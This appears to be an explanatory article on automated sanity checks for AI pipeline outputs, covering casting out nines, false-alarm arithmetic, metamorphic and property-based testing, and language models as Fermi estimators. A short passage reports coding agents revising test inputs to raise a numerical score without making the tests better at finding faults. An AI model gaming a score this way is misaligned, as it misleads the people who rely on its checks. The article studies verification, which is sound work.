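# Automated sanity checks on the final answers of AI pipelines

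## What a sanity check is, and where it goes in an AI pipeline

A sanity check is a quick test that every correct answer passes and some wrong answers fail. A bookkeeper adds up the debits and the credits and sees whether the totals match. An engineer who has computed the weight of a steel beam compares it with the listed weight of a similar one. Each checks for a property the right answer should have, without repeating the calculation, and distrusts the answer if the property is missing.

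The same kind of test is useful in an AI pipeline, a system that splits a large question into parts, has AI models or ordinary programs solve them, and assembles one final answer. The answers to the parts are called components. A top-level verifier automatically tests the assembled answer rather than the components. Many tests that would make good top-level verifiers are much older than computers.

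### Casting out nines

Casting out nines is a way of checking long arithmetic by hand. The Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described it around the year 950. You add up a number's digits, then the digits of the result, and so on until a single digit is left. For example, 9,974 gives 29, then 11, then 2. You reduce every number in the calculation this way, repeat the calculation on the single digits, and compare the outcome with the single digit of the claimed answer.

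The Math Doctors' *Casting Out Nines*, a collection of mathematicians' replies to readers, applies this check to 9,974 + 2,348 = 12,422. The two numbers on the left reduce to 2 and 8, and their sum, 10, reduces to 1. The claimed total reduces to 2, so we can tell it is wrong without redoing the addition. The correct total is 12,322.

The method works because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. A number therefore leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The remainder of a sum or product also follows from the remainders of the numbers that went into it, so a correct answer must have the remainder calculated from them. A wrong answer has that remainder only if it is off by a multiple of 9, so the check catches about 8 in 9 errors if they are random.

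Errors are not all random, and casting out nines misses some kinds every time. The product 9,974 × 2,348 is 23,418,952. If someone swaps the 8 and the 9 and writes 23,419,852, the check still passes because the error, 900, is a multiple of 9. The check misses every swap of digits, since swapping doesn't change the digit sum, and every 0 written in place of a 9. One parent wrote to The Math Doctors after trying to show a friend how well the method worked. She had deliberately chosen a wrong answer, 875 for 5,223 divided by 6, and it passed because 875 × 6 is 5,250, which is too large by 27, another multiple of 9. Passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for an answer to be right.

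Four terms describe how good a check is, and casting out nines illustrates all of them:

- The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags. Here it is 8 in 9, or 89%, for random errors and zero for swapped digits. A detection rate means little without a description of the errors behind it.
- A blind spot is a kind of error that a given check cannot detect however often one runs it. Swapped digits are a blind spot of casting out nines.
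- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the check flags.
- A sound check never flags a correct answer, provided its stated assumptions hold.

Casting out nines is sound for exact arithmetic on whole numbers. If a correct answer of 23,418,952 is rounded to 23,419,000, its digits reduce to 1 instead of 7, so the check rejects an acceptable answer. Assumptions like this are easy to forget. *Automation and Validation*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof covered only objects flying at exactly constant speed and exactly the same height, conditions that real aircraft do not meet.

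Adding a second check lets fewer errors through, but how many fewer depends on which errors it misses. MathPages' *Casting Out Nines* adds a comparison of last digits, which lets only about 1 in 90 random errors through. The swap in 23,419,852 still gets through because the last digit is 2 either way. Casting out elevens, which alternately adds and subtracts the digits and compares remainders on division by 11, takes about as much work. It catches the swap because the swap changes the number by 900, which is not a multiple of 11.

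### Why correct components are not enough

Builders normally start by testing a pipeline's components, and that may be enough for short pipelines with loosely connected parts. In longer pipelines, there are more chances for an error. If a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability a, and errors are independent, then the whole chain is right with probability a to the power n. For steps that are 99% reliable, *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives a probability of 90.4% for ten steps and 36.6% for a hundred. The probability drops below one half at step 69.

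Real systems depart from this formula. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from it but reports that the accuracy of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, changes from step to step, and that the models may correct earlier mistakes. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 office-style jobs, each done by calling simulated web services. Success fell from 93% on single jobs to 74% on chains of 20, or 61% counting the chains that no model passed. Pass rates on the long chains were 33 percentage points higher than the product of the single-job rates. Some of that gap may arise because the tasks were only sparsely linked: in the runs that passed, the median chain of 20 took 14 calls. Long chains are risky, as the 37% figure suggests, but the formula poorly predicts how often a particular chain will succeed.

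Wan and colleagues also found that, excluding the chains that no model passed, 77% of failing runs brought the simulated system to the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. A test that checked only the system's final state would have passed these runs.

Assembly can also go wrong in ways that are harder to notice. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a pipeline with the same models and stages. In one, each stage received only the output of the stage before it, and in the other it also received the original problem. On a set of mathematics problems, Google's small open model gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% in the restricted version, 55.5% in the other, and 79.5% when asked in a single call. The first stage was told to list the numerical quantities and the question, and its list tended to leave out the relations between the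 quantities. A test of that stage could easily miss this, because the model did list the quantities as instructed. In a three-stage version, telling the model to keep the relations as well cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The models tested had 1 to 24 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, so the size of the loss may not carry over, though the newer gemma-4-12B still lost 37 points.

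Sometimes the components contradict each other. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) combines probability estimates from different models. In the worst of 1,876 groups, one model gave a statement a probability of 0.84 and another gave its negation 0.89. These add up to 1.73, but the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. In another group, "A or B" had a probability of 0.03 even though one of the two alone had 0.74. Inspecting each estimate separately would not reveal these contradictions, but one line of code that checks the assembled set does.

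A pipeline can even output a final answer that no agent wrote. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the controlling model, and the surrounding software then produced the final answer instead. They also had a language model read 95 failed runs in full. The original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The evidence a check needs is therefore often already in the record. However, predicting false alarms would require knowing how often successful runs contain similar contradictions, and the sample includes only failures.

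A top-level verifier should run after the pipeline assembles the final answer and before the user sees it. It needs the final answer, the stated inputs and the question. The losses that Bu and colleagues measured are a good reason to supply the question in its original wording, since a verifier that works from an intermediate summary lacks whatever the summary left out. Six kinds of check can be used at this point: a rough estimate of the answer's size, a second calculation by another route, a balance or conservation law, the answer's behaviour in limiting cases, a reconstruction of the inputs from the answer, and a language model's overall judgement. A failed check signals that something is wrong but usually not where, so component tests are still useful for finding the fault.

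### Ordinary code or a language model

A short program or a language model can run a check. A program might test whether a set of probabilities adds up to 1, while a language model might read the question and the answer and judge whether the answer is reasonable. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the two for grading AI output. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it can reject a valid answer that comes in an unexpected form. A model can handle free-form answers and nuance, but it costs more, can give different verdicts on the same answer, and needs calibration against human graders.

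Calibration matters a great deal, because a verifier that flags nearly everything is useless even though its detection rate is excellent. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) planted single errors in the accounts of 43 large American companies and asked language models whether each set of accounts was consistent. Nine of fourteen complete runs flagged between 95% and 100% of the clean accounts. One run flagged no clean accounts and caught every planted error that was visible in the figures, but the same model caught only 79% when the figures were rounded as they would be in a real report. A program that tests whether assets equal liabilities plus equity would have raised no false alarms on the clean accounts, which satisfied that identity, but it would have missed any error that left the identity intact.

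Language models have another weakness as checkers of other language models, because they may judge an answer by how plausible it looks. *Automation and Validation* describes AI results as "plausible by construction", so even a wrong answer is likely to pass such a check. Checking a balance or a digit sum does not depend on how plausible the answer looks.

### How many alarms are real

A check with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Wrong answers that the check flags make up a share pd of all answers, and correct answers that it flags make up (1 − p)f. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

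pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose that p is 1%, d is 97% and f is 4%. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are wrong and the check flags 97 of them. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 correct ones, so about 80% of its 493 alarms are false. The check is still worth having, since only 3 wrong answers remain among the 9,507 that pass. But people who handle mostly false alarms tend to stop checking them.

A good automatic checker came close to those values of d and f in one well-measured case. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and language models on 2,526 bibliography entries, some real and some fabricated. The best arrangements ran a rule-based program first and passed only the undecided entries to a language model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the second stage, the combination caught 97.4% of the fabricated entries and flagged 3.9% of the valid ones. Kim and colleagues had developed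 the program alongside the test set, and they treat the result as an upper bound. GPT-5.1 alone caught 83.7% of the fabricated entries and flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. If 2% of the entries in a bibliography are bad, the formula shows that 4% of the flags from GPT-5.1 alone would be correct.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on p. With d still at 97% and f at 4%, 73% of alarms are real when one answer in ten is wrong, and 98% are real when 63% of answers are wrong, as in the hundred-step chain above. An alarm from the same check therefore deserves less trust as the pipeline improves. A sound check avoids this problem because f is zero, so the second term drops out and every alarm is real for any p. This is a strong argument for using sound checks wherever they are available, even if each catches only a few kinds of error.

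### An example: heating an indoor pool

How much does it cost per year to replace the heat that an indoor swimming pool loses through evaporation? A pipeline might look up or compute six components and multiply them out. The values here are illustrative:

312.5 m² × 0.2 kg/m² per hour × 0.68 kWh/kg × 8,760 hours ÷ 0.85 × 0.10 euro/kWh ≈ 44,000 euros.

The pool is 25 metres long and 12.5 metres wide, and it loses 62.5 kg of water an hour to evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram takes 0.68 kWh, so the pool loses heat at 42.5 kW, or 372,300 kWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. A boiler with an efficiency of 0.85 burns 438,000 kWh of fuel to supply that heat, which costs 43,800 euros at 10 cents per kWh.

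The evaporation rate is the least certain input. Smedegård, Stene and Georges (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of the Pool Cover on the Water Evaporation Rate*, give the standard formula of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and ventilation engineers. Evaporation in kilograms per second is 4 × 10⁻⁵ times the area in square metres, times an activity factor for how busy the pool is, times the difference in kilopascals (kPa) between the vapour pressure at the water surface and that of the room air. The vapour pressure is about 3.78 kPa for water at 28°C and about 2.34 kPa for air at 30°C and 55% humidity. The difference is 1.45 kPa (calculated before rounding), so with an activity factor of 1 the formula gives 0.21 kg per square metre per hour.

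A real pool would probably lose less over a year. ASHRAE recommends a factor of 0.5 for an unoccupied pool, so using a rate of 0.2 around the clock means assuming that people swim all night. The formula is also rough. HPAC Engineering's *Simplified Method of Calculating Evaporation From Swimming Pools* reports that the ASHRAE method deviated from measurements at four occupied public pools by 36.9% on average. Smedegård and colleagues point out that the energy an indoor pool loses also depends strongly on its ventilation system, which the example leaves out.

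A planted error is a mistake that a tester inserts to measure what a check detects. The pool uses four of them.

| Planted error | What the pipeline does | Effect | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit slip | Receives the heat per kilogram as 680 watt-hours and treats it as 680 kWh | 1,000 times too large | 43.8 million euros |
| Days used for hours | Multiplies an hourly loss by 365 instead of 8,760 | 24 times too small | 1,825 euros |
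| Boiler efficiency left out | Does not divide by 0.85 | 15% too low | 37,230 euros |
| Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted | Uses 3.78 kPa where the difference is 1.45 | About 2.6 times too large | About 114,000 euros |

The unit slip, the days and the missing efficiency are errors in how the components are combined, so the bill can be wrong even if every component, including the 680 watt-hours, is correct. The vapour-pressure error is in a single component, the evaporation rate, which it raises from 0.2 to about 0.52 kg per square metre per hour. Few people without experience of pools would find that rate odd, or the resulting bill of 114,000 euros.

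## Deciding what a correct answer must satisfy

Building a top-level verifier starts with writing down what any correct answer must satisfy, preferably before the pipeline has run. Someone who has already seen a bill of 114,000 euros for the pool may well pick an upper limit that allows it. Software testers have the same problem when they derive tests from existing code. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, point out that such tests accept whatever the code currently does, so they catch later changes but not existing errors. They recommend asking what justifies a test's verdict. A verifier's verdict should be based on the question put to the pipeline, the question's stated inputs or a law of nature, not on the pipeline's own output.

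### The pool, before any answer exists

The question specifies the pool, the room, the boiler and the fuel price. We can use these details to write down five properties of the bill without knowing its amount.

| Property | Why it must hold | Planted error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Units | The answer is in euros per year, so all other units must cancel | Days used for hours |
| Bounds | The bill is above zero and at most about 119,000 euros, the cost if the room air were completely dry | Unit slip |
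| Balance | The energy in the fuel, times 0.85, equals the heat lost | Boiler efficiency left out |
| Limit | At 30°C and about 89% humidity, the vapour pressure of the air equals that at the water surface, so evaporation stops and the bill is zero | Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted |
| Scaling | Twice the water surface costs twice as much | None |

The upper bound comes from the ASHRAE formula with an activity factor of 1 and no vapour in the air. The formula is rough, so a builder would leave some margin. The bound misses the vapour-pressure error because forgetting to subtract the vapour in the room air is the same as assuming dry air, and the resulting bill of 114,000 euros is just under the limit. The scaling property misses all four errors because each changes the bill by a factor that doesn't depend on the area.

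The properties also differ in what the verifier needs to check them. It can check the bounds from the bill alone. To check the units and the balance, it needs the pipeline's formula and its figures for heat and fuel. To check the limit and the scaling, it needs results from rerunning the pipeline with different inputs.

### Checking without knowing the right answer

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct. Often no usable oracle exists, which testers call the test-oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route through a large network. It is easy to confirm that the route exists but hard to confirm that no other is shorter. The pool has the same problem, since it uses the pipeline because it doesn't already know the right bill.

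Chen and his co-authors proposed comparing the program's outputs with each other. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change, if at all, when the input is changed in a known way. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) give an AI tester the example sin(π − x) = sin(x) in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*. Suppose a program should take angles in radians but treats them as degrees. For 0.5 it returns 0.0087, which looks plausible to anyone who doesn't know that the right value is 0.4794. For π − 0.5 it returns 0.0461. The two outputs should be equal, so at least one is wrong. This check would miss a program that always returns twice the sine, because its two outputs would still be equal.

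For the route-finder, Chen and colleagues used the rule that a route is the same length in both directions. They wrote a version with a deliberate fault and had it find a route between two points in a small network. Asking for the return route and for the two parts of the original route exposed the fault. They intended the method for programs in everyday use as well as for testing before release, so it suits a verifier. However, it requires at least one extra run, and because AI pipelines can give different answers to the same input, the comparison needs a tolerance wider than that variation.

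Property-based testing applies a general rule to many generated inputs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the rule for a program f as

for every input x: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x)).

Here pre(x) is the precondition, which is true when x is a valid input, and P is the property. A generator draws valid inputs and an oracle tests P on each. Metamorphic relations fit this scheme if P compares two runs. The property may cover only part of what "correct" means. For a sorting program, "the output is in order" is true of every correct answer, but a program that loses half the list can also satisfy it. A second property, that the output contains the same items as the input, rules out such programs.

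### Experts, theory and language models

An engineer who knows pools could write the table above in a few minutes, but most builders don't have an expert for every subject. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes finding good relations as the main obstacle to metamorphic testing. Finding them depends heavily on the tester's knowledge of the field, people without that knowledge tend to find only trivial relations, and teams rarely reuse each other's.

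Li and colleagues therefore derive relations from theory. Their framework, NOETHER, starts from the mathematics that a family of programs shares, such as those that simulate neutrons in a reactor. An expert describes this mathematics once, in eight groups that include symmetries, orderings, limits and time reversal. An algorithm then turns each group into patterns for metamorphic relations. For instance, a symmetry of the equations becomes the rule that transforming the input must transform the output in the matching way.

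NOETHER's algorithm provably misses no relation that its translation rules can reach. A stronger conjecture, that it captures every property one can express in the same mathematics, is false. One of the two counterexamples is the standard fact of reactor safety that inserting two banks of control rods together doesn't have the same effect as the sum of inserting each alone. NOETHER also has no demonstrated advantage, on average, over other automatic methods. It makes most sense for a pipeline that answers many questions of one kind, because the expert's work is then spread over all of them.

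Language models can propose checks for almost any question. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a case from the design of reactor safety systems in which a model, given carefully built prompts and expert feedback, proposed all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. An early trial of ChatGPT on nine systems also produced correct relations, but many others were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. Models are therefore a good source of candidate checks, but we need some other way to choose which ones to keep.

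### How good model-written checks are

Maaz and colleagues built an agent (a language model that can run commands and edit files) to test Python software. It reads a package, proposes properties, tests them and reports the failures it classifies as real. Using Claude Opus 4.1, it produced 984 reports on 100 packages. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% the model ranked highest, and judged 56% to be real faults and 32% worth reporting to the software's maintainers. In a later ranking, 18 of the top 21 reports were real. One real fault violated a bound, with a random-number routine in the NumPy library sometimes returning negative values for a distribution that has none.

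The share was lower when Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with the newer Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. In a sample of 30 failures, 9 were real (30%), against 4 of 30 for a simpler tool that never runs its own tests. In a separate bug hunt, a language model filtered the failures and people read each candidate before reporting it. Of the 180 reports, maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and 68 were still open. Wrong results, rather than crashes or hangs, accounted for 156 of the reports, and the tests needed a property to detect these wrong results.

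Popular software has few faults left, so the formula for real alarms implies that these shares should be higher for a pipeline that makes mistakes more often.

*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) planted 365 errors in 40 Python libraries and asked models to write property-based tests from the documentation. The models found between 42% and 83% of them. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81% when told to write several property-based tests covering the documentation, but only 39% when told to write a test that fails, because it tended to stop after exposing one error. A builder who wants a model to write checks should therefore ask it for every property that the question implies.

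Planted errors can also help identify bad checks. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write metamorphic tests for Java programs, then ran each test with many inputs on the original program and on copies with planted errors. It discarded a test if the original passed less often than the broken copies did. This step halved the false alarms, and the remaining tests found 44% of 50 real bugs. One can screen a pipeline's checks the same way, using answers known to be right and copies with planted errors.

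The model that writes the checks should probably not see those errors. Keles (2026) reports in *Ephyra* that coding agents found 349 bugs in 14 systems with property-based tests. The agents also revised their test inputs to raise a numerical score, and Keles identifies a crucial problem with this: an agent can raise the score without making the tests better at finding faults.

### When a true-sounding rule is false

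A check can reject correct answers if its rule holds only under certain conditions. Maaz and colleagues' agent tested a date library against the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday, and reported a fault because the library returned other weekdays for some years. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the library can also calculate Easter by the older Julian calendar, whose dates don't line up with the modern one. The rule that the way back is as long as the way there also fails when a network has one-way streets, as Chen and colleagues noted in 1998. For the pool, the rule that the energy bought is at least the heat lost holds for a boiler but not for a heat pump, which can deliver 3 kWh of heat for each kWh of electricity.

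Rules about language are especially prone to false alarms. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 relations from earlier research. About 62% of the 937 violations they examined were real faults, Terragni reports in a later column, *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). A typical relation is that paraphrasing the input must not change the answer, but some paraphrases changed the meaning.

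A validity gate tests a rule's preconditions on the case at hand before the rule may raise an alarm. For the pool it could be one line of code that confirms that the heat comes from a boiler. The group behind NOETHER studied such gates in more detail. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, tested neural networks that imitate slow physics simulations, mainly of a fluid flowing past a cylinder. Their gate admits a relation only if it meets four conditions:

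- A physical law or a property of the software supports it.
- The changed input satisfies its preconditions.
- The walls, inlets and outlets keep their meaning after the change, and the two outputs correspond in a known way.
- The tolerance is larger than the error of the measurement itself.

One candidate rule was mirror symmetry, meaning that reflecting the channel should reflect the flow. The gate rejected the exact rule because the cylinder sat 7.2 mm off centre and the grid of calculation points was not symmetric. Li and colleagues kept a looser version as a stress test. The networks failed it in all 180 cases, but the asymmetric grid might have caused the failures. The researchers then built a symmetric grid, for which the gate accepted the exact rule, and the networks failed all 18 cases there too. The failure is therefore a real defect of the networks, although the symmetric channel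 contained no cylinder and so differed from their training data.

Another candidate was that the fluid flowing into each small region must equal the fluid flowing out. On the coarse grid, even the reference simulation seemed to break this rule, so the gate deferred it for lack of a usable tolerance. In a second task, which simulated air flowing past a wing at close to the speed of sound, the gate rejected the rule because it holds only if the density is constant, and the density typically varied by a factor of 2.25 across the flow.

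The relations that remained caught 5 of 10 planted faults. They never caught a fault that multiplied the whole output by a constant, at any factor from 1.1 to 4. The scaling property of the pool also misses such faults, as do many other relations that compare a pipeline only with itself. These relations need to be paired with a check on the absolute size of the answer.

Li and colleagues also had three language models propose 25 relations without seeing the four conditions. A panel of other models then applied the conditions and kept 4 relations, downgraded 2 to stress tests, and rejected or deferred the other 19. In a smaller trial, a different panel accepted 7 of 8 proposals, but its members agreed with each other little more than chance would predict. The share judged valid evidently depends a lot on who the judges are. Li and colleagues didn't compare gated and ungated tests over many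 cases, so their results don't show how many false alarms a gate prevents.

A gate can also be too strict. Jing and colleagues examined a sample of errors that the property-based tests had missed and found that 31% were missed because a precondition filter discarded the inputs that would have revealed them. A verifier should therefore record a skipped check as skipped rather than passed, and take the preconditions from the question where it can. If a pipeline mistakes the boiler for a heat pump and the gate relies on the pipeline's description, the gate will switch off the check that could have exposed the mistake.

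## Checking the size of an answer with a rough estimate

A verifier needs some indication of the right size from outside the pipeline to catch a bill that is 1,000 times too large. This can be a limit that no correct answer crosses, or a rough estimate of the answer. Both take much less work than recalculating the answer by another method, but they mostly catch large errors.

### Hard bounds and estimated bounds

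A hard bound follows from a definition, a law of nature or an input stated in the question. A probability lies between 0 and 1, and a household cannot spend more on heating than it spends in total. A boiler's efficiency cannot exceed 1, because all the heat it delivers comes from the fuel. A check against a hard bound is sound if the bound's assumptions hold.

Those assumptions can be easy to miss when they are part of a definition. Manufacturers often quote efficiencies above 100% for condensing boilers because their figure for the fuel's energy excludes the heat that water vapour carries away in the exhaust gas, and a condensing boiler recovers part of that heat. A verifier that rejects every efficiency above 1 would reject these figures. A hard bound can also be too loose to catch an error. If the pool's pipeline omits the boiler efficiency, the calculated fuel energy equals the heat lost,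 so the implied efficiency is exactly 1, which passes the check.

An estimated bound is based on measurement or judgement, so a correct answer may occasionally cross it. The pool's upper limit of 119,000 euros is partly hard, because the humidity of air can't fall below zero, and partly estimated, because the ASHRAE formula is approximate.

### Building a bracket

One way to estimate a quantity is to argue separately for a rough lower bound and a rough upper bound. For the pool, we can start with how fast the water level falls. An open indoor pool surely loses between 1 and 20 mm of water a day to evaporation. The upper bound is safe because the ASHRAE formula gives only about 13 mm even in completely dry air.

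One millimetre of evaporation a day over roughly 300 m² is 300 litres a day, or about 110,000 kg a year. At 0.7 kWh per kilogram, evaporating that much water takes 77,000 kWh of heat, which requires about 90,000 kWh of fuel and costs 9,000 euros. Twenty millimetres a day would cost 20 times as much, so the estimated range is 9,000 to 180,000 euros a year.

The best single estimate is the geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product), which is about 40,000 euros. It is a factor of 4.5 from each end. The ordinary average, 94,500 euros, is more than ten times the lower end but about half the upper end.

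The comparison with the assembled answer should also use ratios, or equivalently differences between logarithms. The correct bill is 43,800 euros. A bill 24 times too small is off by about 42,000 euros, and one twice too large is off by about 44,000. The two errors are nearly equal in euros, but on a logarithmic scale the first is 1.38 powers of ten and the second is 0.30.

Physicists call such calculations Fermi estimates, after Enrico Fermi, who estimated the strength of the first atomic bomb test from how far the blast carried scraps of paper. His estimate was 10 kilotons of TNT; the accepted value is now 21. Fermi estimates are often more accurate than their inputs suggest because errors in different factors partly cancel. Suppose someone multiplies nine factors and is typically off by a factor of 2 on each. If all the errors go in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of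 2⁹, or 512. If the errors are independent, their standard deviation on a log scale grows only with the square root of the number of factors, so the result is typically off by a factor of 2³, or 8.

### Choosing the threshold

How far apart may the estimate and the assembled answer be before the verifier raises an alarm? Let s be the error of the assembled answer in powers of ten, so that s is 3 for an answer 1,000 times too large, and let e be the error of the estimate. The gap between the two is s − e, and the alarm sounds if the gap is larger than a threshold t in either direction. Suppose that e follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then the probability of an alarm is

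Φ((|s| − t)/σ) + Φ((−|s| − t)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Setting s to zero gives the false-alarm rate, 2Φ(−t/σ).

This example uses σ = 0.5, which puts about two thirds of estimates within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. If the alarm sounds when the answer and the estimate differ by more than a factor of 10, then t = 1, or two standard deviations, and the false-alarm rate is about 5%. The table gives the probability of an alarm at three thresholds for the four pool errors and for an error of exactly 10-fold.

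| Error in the assembled answer | Alarm beyond 3.2-fold | Alarm beyond 10-fold | Alarm beyond 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 32% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Unit slip (1,000-fold) | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.9% |
| Days used for hours (24-fold) | 96% | 78% | 41% |
| 10-fold error | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| Vapour pressure of the room air not subtracted (2.6-fold) | 47% | 12% | 1.5% |
| Boiler efficiency left out (15% too low) | 32% | 5% | 0.3% |

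The check flags an answer with the missing efficiency barely more often than a correct answer, so it cannot reliably catch this error at any useful threshold. It has an even chance of catching an error exactly as large as the threshold. With an estimate of 40,000 euros and a threshold of 10, the verifier flags the bills of 43.8 million and 1,825 euros and passes those of 37,230 and 114,000 euros.

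A threshold of 10 is reasonable only if the estimator is accurate enough. If σ is 1 instead of 0.5, keeping false alarms at 5% requires a threshold of 100, which catches 84% of 1,000-fold errors and 27% of 24-fold errors. The pool's bracket extends 0.65 powers of ten on either side of its midpoint. A builder who expects such brackets to contain the truth 80% of the time is assuming a σ of about 0.5.

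Even 5% is a lot for a pipeline that is rarely wrong, because most of its alarms will then be false.

### How well small language models estimate

A person can write a bracket for one question, but a pipeline that answers thousands of different questions needs an automatic estimator, and a language model is the obvious candidate. The largest test so far covers only small models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from a public collection called realFP. They used 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, 11 of which had fewer than 15 billion, and turned off the models' extended reasoning.

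A single estimate was within half a power of ten of the truth on 12% to 34% of questions, depending on the model. If the errors had been normally distributed with a σ of 0.5 powers of ten, that share would have been 68%. Between 30% and 63% of estimates were off by more than a factor of 100. The most accurate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, came within a factor of 10 on 52.5% of questions, so a verifier that used it with a threshold of 10 would flag nearly half of all correct answers. With a threshold of 100, it would still flag 30% of them.

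The errors also have much longer tails than a normal curve. Even gpt-oss-20b missed by more than a factor of 100 million on 8.7% of questions. This is partly because the answers range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the questions as having possible errors in the answer key, because the models gave similar answers that differed from the key. Removing these questions changed the median error only slightly.

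### Why asking again doesn't help much

If one estimate is unreliable, a natural remedy is to ask for thirty and average them. Whether this works depends on how much of the error the thirty answers share. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error of each answer, in powers of ten, into three parts:

e = μ + c + u.

Here μ is the model's average error over all questions, c is the further error shared by all its answers to one question, and u is the scatter of the individual answer. Suppose a model overestimates how much water pools lose by a factor of ten. Its thirty estimates of the pool's bill will then scatter around 440,000 euros, so their average will also be close to 440,000.

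Let A be the variance of c from question to question and B the average variance of u. The average of N answers has an expected squared error of

μ² + A + B/N.

Collecting more answers shrinks only the last term. For the median model, A made up 90.6% of A + B. If ρ is that share, N answers are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Thirty answers are therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent answers, and that number would barely increase however many more we collected.

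In the experiment, teams of thirty copies of a model reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7% and at most 5.4%. Fortuna and Bertalanič calculated that the error would have fallen by 74% to 79% if each model's answers had scattered around the truth. The copies' answers were already independent, since one copy's scatter was practically uncorrelated with another's, but they centered on the wrong value. Running the copies in separate sessions or on separate machines would therefore not help.

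Close agreement among an estimator's answers can mislead a builder who treats it as a sign of accuracy. On at least half of the questions, the middle three of Qwen3-14B's five answers were identical or nearly identical, yet its median error was a factor of 36.

All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which accounts for part of the shared error. For the median model, the two tendencies balanced at about 10⁶. The line fitted to Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model, implies that it overestimates a quantity of 1,000 about 9-fold and underestimates a quantity of a billion about 18-fold. A verifier would therefore tend to judge very small correct answers too small and very large ones too large. This bias explains a median of only 17% of the variance of c.

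A correction learned from questions with known answers removed the models' overall bias but left A almost unchanged. It reduced the error in individual answers by a median of 2.7%.

Letting the copies debate made them agree without making them much more accurate, so agreement after a debate is poor evidence that an estimate is right. Each copy in a team of five answered, then saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. The typical spread within a team fell by 93%, but the standard deviation of the shared error stayed at 2.64 powers of ten. Compared with a single answer, the total error fell by 2.1% for fifteen times the computation. Copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. A software bug showed some copies a misread version of another copy's number, but excluding those teams did not change the result.

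Mixing different models helped more. Teams of five models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of the same models. The gain was small because different models tend to err on the same questions and in the same direction. None of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried was significantly better than a team made up only of gpt-oss-20b copies, so a builder gains more from choosing the best estimator than from adding weaker ones.

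The researchers also had models list the factors of an estimate and leave the multiplication to a calculator. This made the estimates much worse, and the share of answers off by more than 100-fold rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. They explain that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than a single wrong intuitive guess. Telling each model to use a different method, such as setting lower and upper bounds or comparing with a familiar quantity, reduced error by 4.6%, but they tried so many variations that this could be chance.

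Averaging estimates is worthwhile when their scatter is large compared with the error they share. On 15 questions about how many objects fit in a container, gpt-oss-20b's estimates had an unusually large scatter, and averaging thirty of them cut the error by 21.7%.

### Larger models

The evidence on frontier models is thinner but more encouraging. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 five Fermi problems, 30 times each. Every model's median answer was within a factor of 2.4 of the reference value on every problem. These are the median answers divided by the reference values:

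| Quantity | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Restaurant spending per person relative to the US budget deficit | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Petrol a car uses in its lifetime | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Units of blood donated per day | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

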